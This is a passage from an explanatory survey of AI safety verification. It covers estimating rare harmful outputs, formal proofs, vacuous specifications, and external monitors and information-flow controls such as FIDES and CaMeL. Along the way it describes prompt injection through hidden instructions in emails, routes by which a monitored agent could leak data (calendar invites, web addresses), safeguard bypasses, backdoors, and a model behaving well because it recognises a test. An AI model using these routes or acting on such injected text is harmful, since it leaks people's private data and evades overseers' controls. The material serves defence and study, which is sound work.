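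### Estimating the rate of rare answers

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so they may refuse a request from one user and fulfil the same request from another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models, without any tricks to get round their safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose at random in the usual way and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the most cautious model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

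Angell and colleagues can estimate such rates from far fewer answers by importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They first make an unsafe version of the model by comparing its internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding the difference to its activity while it writes. This version often gives harmful answers. For each one, they calculate how likely the original model was to write the same text and weight the answer accordingly.

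Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each then counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer, so the estimated rate is 0.05 in 500, or one in 10,000. Testers who sampled 500 answers from the original model would most likely have seen no harmful ones.

In the experiments, these estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers per request, while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The ordinary answers totaled more than three million per model, so testing can exceed Kaur's ceiling of 100,000 trials when models are small and grading is automatic. But those answers covered only 313 requests, so they provide much less information than three million independent attempts would.

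The method also showed that a low rate of harmful answers to one wording of a request is poor evidence about other wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests without trying to defeat the safeguards. One original request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and the model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of less than one in a million of answering it harmfully. For one of its 25 rephrasings, the estimated chance was 19%.

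Researchers used risk estimates for 30% of a set of rephrased requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. However, they divided the requests at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups. The result therefore does not show that developers could predict the risk from a new kind of request.

Importance sampling can also underestimate the rate of harmful answers, which is a more dangerous weakness for verification. If the original model has a way of giving harmful answers that the unsafe version seldom uses, a limited sample will usually miss it. Comparing the estimate with one from ordinary sampling can expose this error when the rate is around one in 10,000, but not when it is one in a billion. The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, and Angell and colleagues have not yet tested it on models that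 reason before answering or on longer conversations.

### Lower bounds for a single prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimate with a guaranteed minimum. A language model writes in tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its possible answers to a prompt therefore form a tree, and the probability of any branch is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

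Their program searches the tree for harmful branches, guided by the same kind of internal signal that Angell and colleagues use, and adds the probability of each one it finds to a running total. It counts the whole branch because, by their definition, an answer that has become harmful remains harmful however it continues. The total can never exceed the true probability of harm, because it includes only harmful branches and counts each one once. If the search misses some harmful branches, the total is smaller but still a valid lower bound.

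In one experiment, researchers asked a small Llama model for the best ways to rob a bank. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search proved that the chance of a harmful answer was at least 1.3 in a million at one setting of the model's randomness. The same budget allowed ordinary sampling of only about 35 short answers. None were harmful, so the 95% confidence interval ran from zero to 10%. A real test would sample many more answers. For Phi-4 and a different prompt, the best lower bound was about three in 100 trillion.

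The guarantee also depends on what counts as harmful. In several of the experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. The program therefore proved how often the model would use those terms, which doesn't establish how often it would give someone useful help in causing harm.

A lower bound can refute a safety claim but cannot establish one. If a developer promised a rate below one in a million for the bank-robbery prompt, the result would prove the promise false. If the developer instead promised a rate below one in 36,500, the result would not settle whether the promise was true, because the unexplored branches might contain almost no harm or a great deal. To prove this second promise true, the program would have to find harmless branches that together make up more than 99.997% of the probability. That is impractical for answers of any length, and it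 would cover only one prompt.

### The assumptions behind the count

The figure of 110,000 clean attempts holds only if the attempts are independent. Testers often write a few thousand templates and produce variants of each, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Suppose each template has 25 variants, with a correlation of 0.1 between their results. The standard correction that Kaur uses divides the number of attempts by 1 + 24 × 0.1. The 110,000 attempts are then equivalent to about 32,000 independent ones, which support a limit of one in 11,000.

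Repeating the same prompt has a similar drawback. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats repeated answers as independent but calls this an approximation. Conditions on the company's servers may affect many answers at once, which would make the calculated uncertainty too small. The worst case is a model that recognises the test and behaves well because of it. All its answers then depend on that one judgement, and Kaur points out that the whole test can provide no more information than the judgement does.

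Test inputs must also occur in the same proportions as in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures an accuracy of 94%, while one with the opposite mix measures 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could correct the result by reweighting it, because the number of cats and dogs in Germany is known, but nobody knows the corresponding mix of malicious requests to a chatbot.

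The system must also stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much harm it can do. Strictly, a developer who retrains the chatbot after a failure therefore has to start counting again from zero. Companies that update their models every few weeks can carry over earlier results only if they show that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

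Finally, the formula treats failures as chance events, but an attacker searches for them. At the permitted rate, 1,000 independent attempts have a 2.7% chance of getting an answer. Someone who learns from each refusal, or finds a wording like the one that worked on Phi-4, will do much better. A developer could set the limit per campaign instead of per attempt, but each trial would be a full campaign by a skilled attacker. Verifying even a limit of one success in 100 campaigns would require about 300 campaigns without a success.

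### What prior knowledge adds

Bayesian statistics lets engineers combine what they already know about a system with test results, but this often reduces the amount of testing needed by less than they hope. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an engineer wants 50% confidence that a program will run for a million hours without failing but can test it for only 1,000. The test adds so little evidence that the engineer must have about that much confidence before it begins.

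A full Bayesian calculation also requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the engineer states only one limited belief and calculates with the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with it.

Suppose an engineer is 90% confident, before testing, that the chatbot answers no more than one malicious attempt in a million. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one in a million and a 10% chance that it is just above the limit of one in 36,500. The odds that the chatbot meets the limit therefore start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. About 28,000 clean attempts are enough to raise them that far, roughly a quarter of the original number.

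| Confidence before testing | Clean attempts needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 112,000 |
| 90% | About 28,000 |
| 95% | None |

As the last row shows, a sufficiently confident engineer need not test at all, which is dangerous. The belief therefore needs its own evidence, such as a record of earlier products made the same way. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded all n times it was used, and nothing else is known, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which would justify the 90% in the example.

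They consider even this optimistic, because a new product always differs somewhat from earlier ones. A chatbot developer would also have to know that ten earlier models each answered no more than one malicious attempt in a million. To show this by testing, the developer would have to make three million malicious attempts on each model and get no answer to any of them.

Other grounds for confidence, such as a detailed analysis of the design, may also be unreliable. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses supporting claims of very rare accidents are often wrong. Suppose the engineer in the example starts with 90% confidence that the chatbot meets its limit, when the evidence justifies only 50%. The test will stop after 28,000 clean attempts, and the engineer will report 95% confidence when the justified figure is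 68%.

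## Verification by mathematical proof

Testers can try only some of a system's possible inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated set, including those nobody would think to try. It can therefore establish that a failure never happens for any input in that set. However, the proof applies to a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and engineers still have to show that the description matches the real ones.

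### Properties that a single run can break

A run is the sequence of states that a system passes through, and it may have no end. A safety property has the form "this bad thing never happens". The computer scientists Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave the standard definition in 1985. A property is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at some definite point, after which nothing can repair the breach. In symbols, P is a safety property if, for every run σ that is not in P, there is a step i such that:

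σ₀σ₁…σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β

The requirement "the car never touches the vehicle ahead" fits this definition, because no later driving can undo a collision. "The agent eventually answers every applicant" does not fit, because an applicant who has waited a year may still get a reply tomorrow.

Two demands on the office agent also fall outside the definition. One is a limit of one leak per 100,000 messages, if it means a long-run average, because an agent that leaks a file in its first message may still meet the limit later. The other is that emails must reveal nothing about a private appointment. To check this, an engineer has to compare what the agent wrote with what it would have written if the appointment had been different, which takes more than one run. Doshi and colleagues' rule about labelled data avoids this problem, because each forbidden transfer happens at a specific call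 to the email tool.

A convenient way to prove a safety property is to find a condition that is true at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad event. The proof of the safe following distance uses this method.

For a program that takes an input and returns an output, engineers usually write the claim to be proved as {P} C {Q}. This means that if the input satisfies the precondition P and the program C finishes, the output satisfies the postcondition Q. Suppose C is the agent's mail filter, P is "the message has a label", and Q is "if the label is 'recruitment' and the address is unlisted, the decision is 'block'". A proof covers labelled messages of any length, but not unlabelled ones. A filter that never finishes also satisfies the claim, so engineers prove separately that the filter finishes.

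### A neural network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training. To verify one, engineers choose a region of inputs and a condition on the output, then try to prove that the condition holds for every input in the region.

Take an invented network that decides when a car brakes. Its inputs are the closing speed s, in tens of metres per second, and the gap g, in tens of metres. It has two hidden neurons, a and b, and one output, y:

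a = max(0, s − g + 1)

b = max(0, s − g − 1)

y = a − b

The car brakes if y is above zero. The input region is s from 2 to 4 and g from 1 to 2, so the car is closing at 20 to 40 m/s with 10 to 20 metres left. The output condition is that y is above zero everywhere in this region. The simplest method passes the lowest and highest possible values through the network, one step at a time.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
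|---|---|---|
| s − g | 0 | 3 |
| a | 1 | 4 |
| s − g − 1 | −1 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 2 |
| y = a − b | −1 | 4 |

The lower bound of −1 does not establish whether the car always brakes. It is too low because it combines the lowest a with the highest b, which never occur together. The lowest a occurs only when s − g is 0, and the highest b only when it is 3.

A verifier can remove this error by splitting the problem into cases. If s − g is at most 1, then b is zero and y equals a, which is at least 1. If s − g is above 1, then y is (s − g + 1) − (s − g − 1), which is 2. The output y is at least 1 in both cases, so the car always brakes.

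Each neuron that can be either zero or positive may double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Modern verifiers avoid most of this splitting by using straight lines as bounds. In this region, b is at most ⅔(s − g), so y is at least 1 + ⅓(s − g), which is again at least 1. On larger networks these lines fit less tightly, and verifiers split cases only where the bounds are too loose.

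The proof covers infinitely many combinations of speed and gap, but not a gap of 21 metres. It also does not show that the car avoids a collision, because at a closing speed of 40 m/s with 10 metres left, the car has a quarter of a second before impact, which is too short for any brakes to stop it.

### From aircraft networks to image classifiers

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a verifier that splits cases only when necessary. They tested it on 45 networks for a prototype system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 hidden neurons and took five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Reluplex proved several properties, including limits on the network's scores when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. It also found an input that violated another property.

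Such proofs usually treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that an attacker can use this difference to make a network produce a wrong output even though a verifier has certified it.

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with case splitting, won every year from 2021 to 2025. The networks tested have ranged from the aircraft networks to VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters (the numbers set in training). The transformers tested, which are the type of network behind chatbots, have had fewer than 100,000 parameters, whereas leading chatbots have hundreds of billions or more.

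The verification problems for the largest networks concern tiny changes to individual images, so parameter counts alone exaggerate the progress. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, observed that verifiers could handle only networks with few neurons or problems in which few inputs could change. They recommended statistical guarantees for learned components instead, partly because failures in such components are so easy to find that a perfect component seems unlikely.

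A proof covers a chosen region of inputs, and faster verifiers would not make that region easier to choose. An engineer can describe "an aircraft more than ten miles away" in numbers, but cannot describe "every image that contains a pedestrian" that way. Verifiers therefore start from one photograph and prove that the network's answer stays the same under any slight change to the pixels. If the network misses the pedestrian in the original photograph, the proof guarantees that it will miss the pedestrian in every altered version.

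### Guaranteed Safe AI

Proofs about a network's outputs do not cover what those outputs do to people. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to include these effects by giving an AI system a quantitative guarantee with three parts:

| Part | Role | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain | How vehicles move and brake on wet and dry roads |
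| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | Fewer than a stated number of collisions per million hours |
| Verifier | Supplies a checkable proof or bound that the system meets the specification, given the world model | A proof about the braking software |

The world model serves as the environment assumptions, and the safety specification serves as the requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues, whose specifications could even require an AI system to be truthful, use "safety" more broadly than Alpern and Schneider do. The strongest guarantee would be a proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs. Weaker guarantees include an upper limit on the probability of harm and an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation.

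They argue for this approach on the grounds that testing cannot give enough confidence in dangerous systems. Someone could hide a backdoor that testers have no practical way to find. Even after months of evaluation before release, users bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards within a day. They also point out that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. But bridge builders could draw on a well-established physics of loads and materials, and nothing comparable exists for people's responses to a chatbot.

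Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that nobody has models of biology or the physical world good enough to support strong guarantees. To cover the risk of biological weapons, such a model would have to predict who reads an AI system's answer, what they do with it and how a pathogen spreads.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can be inexact if it errs on the side of caution by including more possible outcomes than could really occur. With such a model, the car only has to keep a longer gap, but the chatbot would be unable to answer any questions about biology.

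Another objection is that nobody can write a full definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, but point to formal theories of harm and causation and to definitions that suit a particular setting. They also suggest using several specifications at once, or a possibly learned probability distribution over specifications. A mistake in any one specification would then be less serious, but this does not help with a harm that all of them omit, and people would still have to validate a learned specification.

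The third objection is that a proof is only as good as its premises. They build this limit into their definition, which makes every guarantee relative to a world model. Reviewers can at least dispute an explicit model, whereas test reports often leave unstated the assumption that real inputs will resemble the test inputs. This advantage shrinks if the model is too long or too technical for anyone to review.

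The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, put £59 million into a related programme called Safeguarded AI. The agency originally planned to develop tools for writing models and proofs, train AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the result in areas such as energy networks. In late 2025 it dropped the separate training effort because general-purpose models were improving so fast, and concentrated on the tools. Nobody has yet produced a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose chatbot.

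### Proofs written by AI

Proofs used to be too expensive for most software. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of code, and verifying it took about 20 person-years. Language models can now do most of this work, and nobody has to trust them to do it correctly. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

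Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes using its model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic and its partner company, Theorem, started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. For each test, they asked Claude to prove that the test program ends normally on every input, without a crash or memory error.

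The proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs of up to 64 megabytes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026). In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to a Russian news report (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). One bug let an attacker write past the end of a memory buffer in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. These bugs are good evidence that the statements being proved were demanding, since an empty statement would also have been true of the faulty code.

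Google DeepMind has applied the same approach to encryption. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that AI agents wrote over three million lines of proof to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging rather than Signal's whole library.

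*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) lists what people must still trust after such a proof: the definitions, the mathematical model of the machine and the proof checker. Keles therefore wants developers to state which properties they have proved instead of calling the software "formally verified". Both projects verified compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The Anthropic proofs still depend on models of a RISC-V processor and of the Linux operating system.

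These methods can address some named risks, such as an attacker taking over the office agent's server through a memory error in the code that reads attachments, or the agent emailing a file labeled "confidential" to an unlisted address. Engineers can prove that the mail filter blocks every such email, whatever the AI model tries to send, because the filter is an ordinary program. They can also prove that a car's control software brakes whenever the measured gap is too short.

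None of these proofs shows that the label or the measured gap is correct. For the chatbot, engineers could prove that every answer passes through a classifier before the user sees it, but not that the classifier recognises dangerous answers.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

A valid proof is useless if the statement it proves requires too little of the program. In the extreme case, the statement is vacuous, meaning that any program satisfies it. This happens when no input satisfies the precondition or when every output satisfies the postcondition.

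Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from *FaithformBench* (Cornish and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI systems translate mathematics into formal language. One system had to translate the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Since anything follows from an impossible assumption, the false claim became provable.

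Weak statements are harder to notice. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program that always returns 0 would then pass, even for the list 5, 3, 7. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that should pick the shortest list from a collection. Its postcondition fixes the length of the result but does not require the result to come from the collection, so given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the program could return [9] and still pass.

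Such faults are common when a language model writes the specification as well as the proof. Wang and colleagues examined 13,716 programs with AI-written specifications. Only 42.3% of those the verifier accepted also passed further checks for vacuity, agreement with worked examples and equivalence to a reference specification. The true share of good specifications may be higher, because failing to prove two specifications equivalent does not show that they differ. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 61 reference specifications that their screening had flagged, and found likely defects in 36.

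Vempaty and colleagues reproduced another team's method for generating verified code. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the method's answers to one set of programming problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, the verifier checked properties such as whether the program would finish, but not whether it returned the right answer.

A model can also copy a program's mistake into the specification it writes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models incorrect code along with the requirement it was supposed to meet, and some of the resulting specifications accepted the code. With GPT-5.5, 82% of these specifications repeated the code's mistake, and the rest were too weak to rule it out.

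Developers can detect many of these faults automatically. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) proposes that every specification come with a proof that at least one input satisfies the precondition and leads to an acceptable output. As a second check, developers deliberately put faults into the program and confirm that the proof then fails. For example, if an engineer changes the mail filter to let one labelled file through and the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak.

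These checks cannot show that a strict specification requires the right behavior. In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, every proof referred to a separately written specification, yet 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed tests withheld from the system. Hickey therefore wants engineers to review specifications of perhaps 25 lines instead of thousands of lines of code.

### Whether undecidability rules out proof

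Some critics argue that better tools can never make AI safety provable. They rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which shows that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program does.

Suppose, for example, that a checker could always determine whether a program will leak a certain file. Take any program H and write a new program that first runs H, without access to the file, and then leaks the file. The new program leaks the file if and only if H finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

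The theorem has several premises, and not all of them apply to a developer with a product to verify.

| Premise | Does it apply to the developer? |
|---|---|
| The property concerns what the program does, not how its text looks | Yes |
| Some programs have the property and others lack it | Yes |
| The checker must judge every possible program | No, only the product |
| Programs may use unlimited memory | No, though a real computer has far too many states to search one by one |
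| The checker must always give a correct yes or no | No, it may reject any program that it cannot prove safe |

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument to general AI systems that rewrite themselves. The paper concedes that an algorithm can check any one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, although this may take impossibly long. But it cites a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot which implies that no algorithm can certify a safety property across all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this matters because a system that modifies itself may turn into any of them.

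The paper's central claim is that no algorithm can tell in advance whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after its next modification. This does not follow from the stated premises. In the paper's example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the modification produces a program that answers at most one input. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. For some other kinds of modification the prediction is impossible, but the paper would need further premises to show that AI systems modify themselves in one of these ways.

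Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only "narrow" AI can have a lasting safety certificate. This follows largely from the paper's definitions, under which a system is no longer general once the function it computes stops changing. A chatbot whose parameters stay fixed between updates would then be narrow, however many subjects it could discuss.

### Software built together with its proof

If developers write each program together with a proof that it is safe, they do not need a general procedure for deciding whether any given program is safe. Whoever writes the program knows why it should work and can put that reason into the proof. Finding a proof for an arbitrary program may be impossible, but checking a finished proof is routine because a proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones.

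AI agents already verify code they write. The blog post *log who watches the watchers* reports that ten agents built an implementation of the compression format zlib and proved it correct without human help. The extra cost can be moderate. Hickey cites an experiment with five software components. In it, an agent that also specified and verified its code cost at most 2.9 times as much as one that only wrote it, and less than 1.4 times as much for three of the components.

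The same method can cover a system that modifies itself. A fixed outer program accepts a new version only if it comes with a valid proof that it has the safety property. If the first version has the property, every later version has it too. Gumbau Mezquita discusses code that carries its own proof, but counts it as a sacrifice because the system can no longer change freely. The outer program will indeed reject some safe improvements for lack of a proof. This slows improvement but doesn't make the system less safe, and aircraft makers already accept similar delays when they have to certify changes before using them.

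Mathematical proof helps much less with learned components. Training adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs fit the data, but this does not give developers a reason why the network is safe that they could use in a proof. Researchers can train small networks to be easier to verify, which might suit a braking controller with a few numerical inputs. For the chatbot, developers still lack a specification of "real help" to verify it against.

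## Enforcing a limit from outside the model

Engineers can prove far more about an ordinary program than about a large learned model, so they can place the requirement on a program that stands between the model and the world. The model may propose any action, and the program determines which ones take effect.

### Interlocks, fallbacks and permissions

The simplest device of this kind is an interlock, which makes a dangerous action impossible under certain conditions. A microwave oven's door switch cuts the power when the door opens, whatever the oven's software is doing. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from the 1980s, used software in place of the hardware interlocks that had protected patients on earlier models, and six patients received massive overdoses.

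A car at 108 km/h cannot simply cut its power, so it needs a safe fallback. Zheng and colleagues recommend Simplex, in which a learned controller drives while a monitor checks for danger, and a simpler, verified controller takes over if the monitor detects any. The monitor has to switch controllers while the simpler one can still prevent a collision. In the earlier example, the safe gap was about 83 metres with a response time of half a second. If monitoring and switching add a tenth of a second, the same formula gives about 89 metres. The car travels about three metres further before it brakes, and because the formula assumes that it accelerates during the delay, it needs over two metres more to stop. The monitor also needs a correct measurement of the gap. If it uses the same faulty radar as the learned controller, it will not detect the danger.

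Permissions are the usual control for the office agent. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access its task requires. An agent that sorts job applications does not need permission to delete them. But if it needs access to both the recruitment database and external email, it can use them together to leak a file.

Workplace safety specialists rank such measures in a hierarchy of controls, a more detailed version of the order that ISO and IEC prescribe. Measures near the top depend least on anyone behaving well.

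| Control | Example for the office agent | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | The agent cannot open recruitment files | Correct access settings |
| Substitution | The agent gets copies without names or contact details | Complete removal of those details |
| Engineering control | A program checks every outgoing message | Correct labels and a check that the agent cannot bypass |
| Administrative control | The agent's instructions forbid leaks, or staff approve each message | An obedient model or attentive staff |

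An instruction in the agent's prompt is like a warning sign, so it ranks lowest among the controls. Human approval is weaker than it sounds. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that people tire of confirming actions and that attackers can trick them into confirming.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that a monitor that can only watch a program and halt it can enforce only safety properties, which have the form "this bad thing never happens". The monitor checks each step before the program takes it, but has no information about what the program would do next or might have done instead. It has to decide from the run so far, so any breach must show at a definite step. It also cannot enforce a rule that depends on comparing several runs, because it observes only one.

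One of his examples is the rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a state called "no file read", where it allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to a second state, where it halts the program if the program tries to send a message. The monitor needs to store only whether the program has read a file.

A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, it cannot enforce a rule that nobody may wait more than 60 seconds for a resource, because time keeps passing after it halts the program. It can enforce a limit of 60 program steps. The car's rule to start braking within half a second is also a limit on real time, so engineers have to show separately that the fallback is fast enough.

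A monitor that can only halt the agent also cannot ensure that the agent eventually replies to every applicant. A monitor that can insert or suppress actions can enforce some properties of this kind, for instance by sending an overdue acknowledgement itself.

Any such guarantee holds only if every relevant step passes through the monitor and the program cannot alter the monitor. Schneider points out that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them deeply buried. A monitor that checks only email will miss information that an office agent sends in a calendar invitation or by opening a web page whose address contains text from a file.

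A monitor that enforces a stricter rule than the one required also enforces the required rule. At the extreme, a monitor that halts the agent as soon as it starts prevents every leak. Developers therefore also need to require that the agent do useful work.

### A rule about data and recipients

The rule against sending after reading would prevent the office agent from doing most of its job. Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, use a rule that depends on the recipient, much like the one for the calendar agent. Information may go out only if everyone who will receive it may read it. If R is the set of recipients and S is the set of permitted readers, the rule is:

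R ⊆ S

A program labels each piece of data with the set S of people who may read it. When the agent combines data, the program labels the result with only the names that appear on every original label, because only people who may read all of the data may read the result.

| Data | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| An applicant's file | Ana, Ben, Chloe |
| The salary range for the post | Ben, Chloe, Dev |
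| Any text based on both | Ben, Chloe |

Suppose an application contains a hidden instruction to forward the file to an outside address, and the model follows it. Before the email tool runs, the program checks the address against the label and blocks the message because the recipient is not a permitted reader. It would do the same if the model had misunderstood its task or tried to leak the file without being instructed to. Translating or paraphrasing the file would not get the message past this check, because the label applies to everything the model writes after reading the file.

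The earlier requirement on this agent was fewer than one leak per 100,000 messages when 1% of incoming mail was malicious. Testing it would take about 300,000 messages without a leak, and the result would hold only for similar attacks. With the check in place, engineers can prove that no message breaks the rule, however much of the incoming mail is malicious. The proof assumes that the labels are correct and that no message bypasses the check, so a leak can occur only if one of these assumptions fails. The company can audit the labels by examining a sample of files.

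An attacker could still use the agent to mislead people who are allowed to read the data, for instance by having it tell Ben that an applicant has withdrawn. Costa and colleagues therefore add a second label, which records whether data comes from a trusted source. The agent may take a consequential action only if it bases the decision entirely on trusted data.

Developers can require both rules or relax one. If they require only the rule about trust, a user can deliberately send a file to an outside recruiter. *Flowsh* (2026), which describes a command-line tool for agents, explains that allowing any action that meets either rule has a similar effect, because data can then reach an unauthorised reader only if no attacker influenced the decision. Relaxing a rule removes some protection against the model itself, because the label records where information came from, and a model can make a harmful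 mistake using only trusted information.

### CaMeL and its successors

These rules can stop an ordinary agent from doing its job. Once its model reads an email from a stranger, the program treats all the model's later decisions as untrusted and blocks the agent's consequential actions. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this problem in 2025 with CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains CaMeL's design and builds on it.

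Suppose a user asks the agent to send an application to the interviewer named in Ben's latest email. A planning model receives only this request. It writes a short program that finds the email, gets the interviewer's address from it, fetches the application and sends it to that address. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the email and extracts the address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. It checks the tags against the policy before each tool call.

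A hidden instruction in the email cannot add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the email. It could still make the other model extract the attacker's address instead of the interviewer's. Separating the two models, as Simon Willison proposed in 2023, does not prevent this. CaMeL does, because its interpreter checks the tags and will not send the application to anyone who isn't permitted to read it.

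*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks with "comparable task performance" on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data agents use. "Comparable" could still mean some loss of useful work.

Costa and colleagues measured the performance loss for their system, FIDES, which hides data from the planning model only when reading it would restrict what the agent may do next. With the policy checks off, FIDES performed 6.3% worse than a basic agent on AgentDojo tasks. With the checks on, it stopped every attack in the benchmark and completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Without the checks, every design tested, including FIDES, was vulnerable to some attacks, so separating the models was not enough to prevent them.

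Both models are now old. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to multi-agent systems, predicts that the loss of useful work will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Better planning cannot recover every lost task, though. If a user asks the agent to complete whatever is due today on a to-do list, the agent must read the list to know what to do. If strangers can add items to the list, the developer must either restrict the task or let untrusted text influence the agent's actions.

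As a compromise for some of these tasks, FIDES lets the planning model send the isolated model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email contains an application. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, which is too little to hold a hidden instruction. A policy may therefore allow the agent to act on the answer, although an attacker can still make it wrong.

Labels also accumulate, an effect called label creep. An agent that has read files from five departments may write only to people allowed to read all five, and there may be no such people. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. The loss of useful work depended strongly on how the parts of a system were connected, with correlations of up to 0.96, and the number of agents and their tools mattered too. Better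 design reduced the loss but could not eliminate it. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need declassification, a controlled way to relax a label.

*CaMeLoT* uses a verifier to examine CaMeL's written plans before they run, with a logic for statements about the order of events. The verifier can therefore address requirements that something must eventually happen, which a monitor that can only halt the system cannot enforce.

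### Secrets that escape by inference

Even with correct labels, a recipient can learn a secret from an action that the rule allows. Suppose a user tells the agent to book a ground-floor room if an applicant's file mentions a wheelchair. Reception is allowed to see room bookings, and the booking contains no text from the file, but a receptionist who knows the instruction can infer from a ground-floor booking that the file mentions a wheelchair.

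Costa and colleagues accept this gap. FIDES controls the direct movement of data, but an observer may still learn something from which actions the agent takes, or when. To close the gap completely, the program would have to forbid almost every visible action after the agent reads private data, which they consider too restrictive. Schneider's result implies that no halting monitor can close the gap precisely, because it has no information about what the agent would have done with a different file. It can only enforce a stricter rule that also blocks harmless actions.

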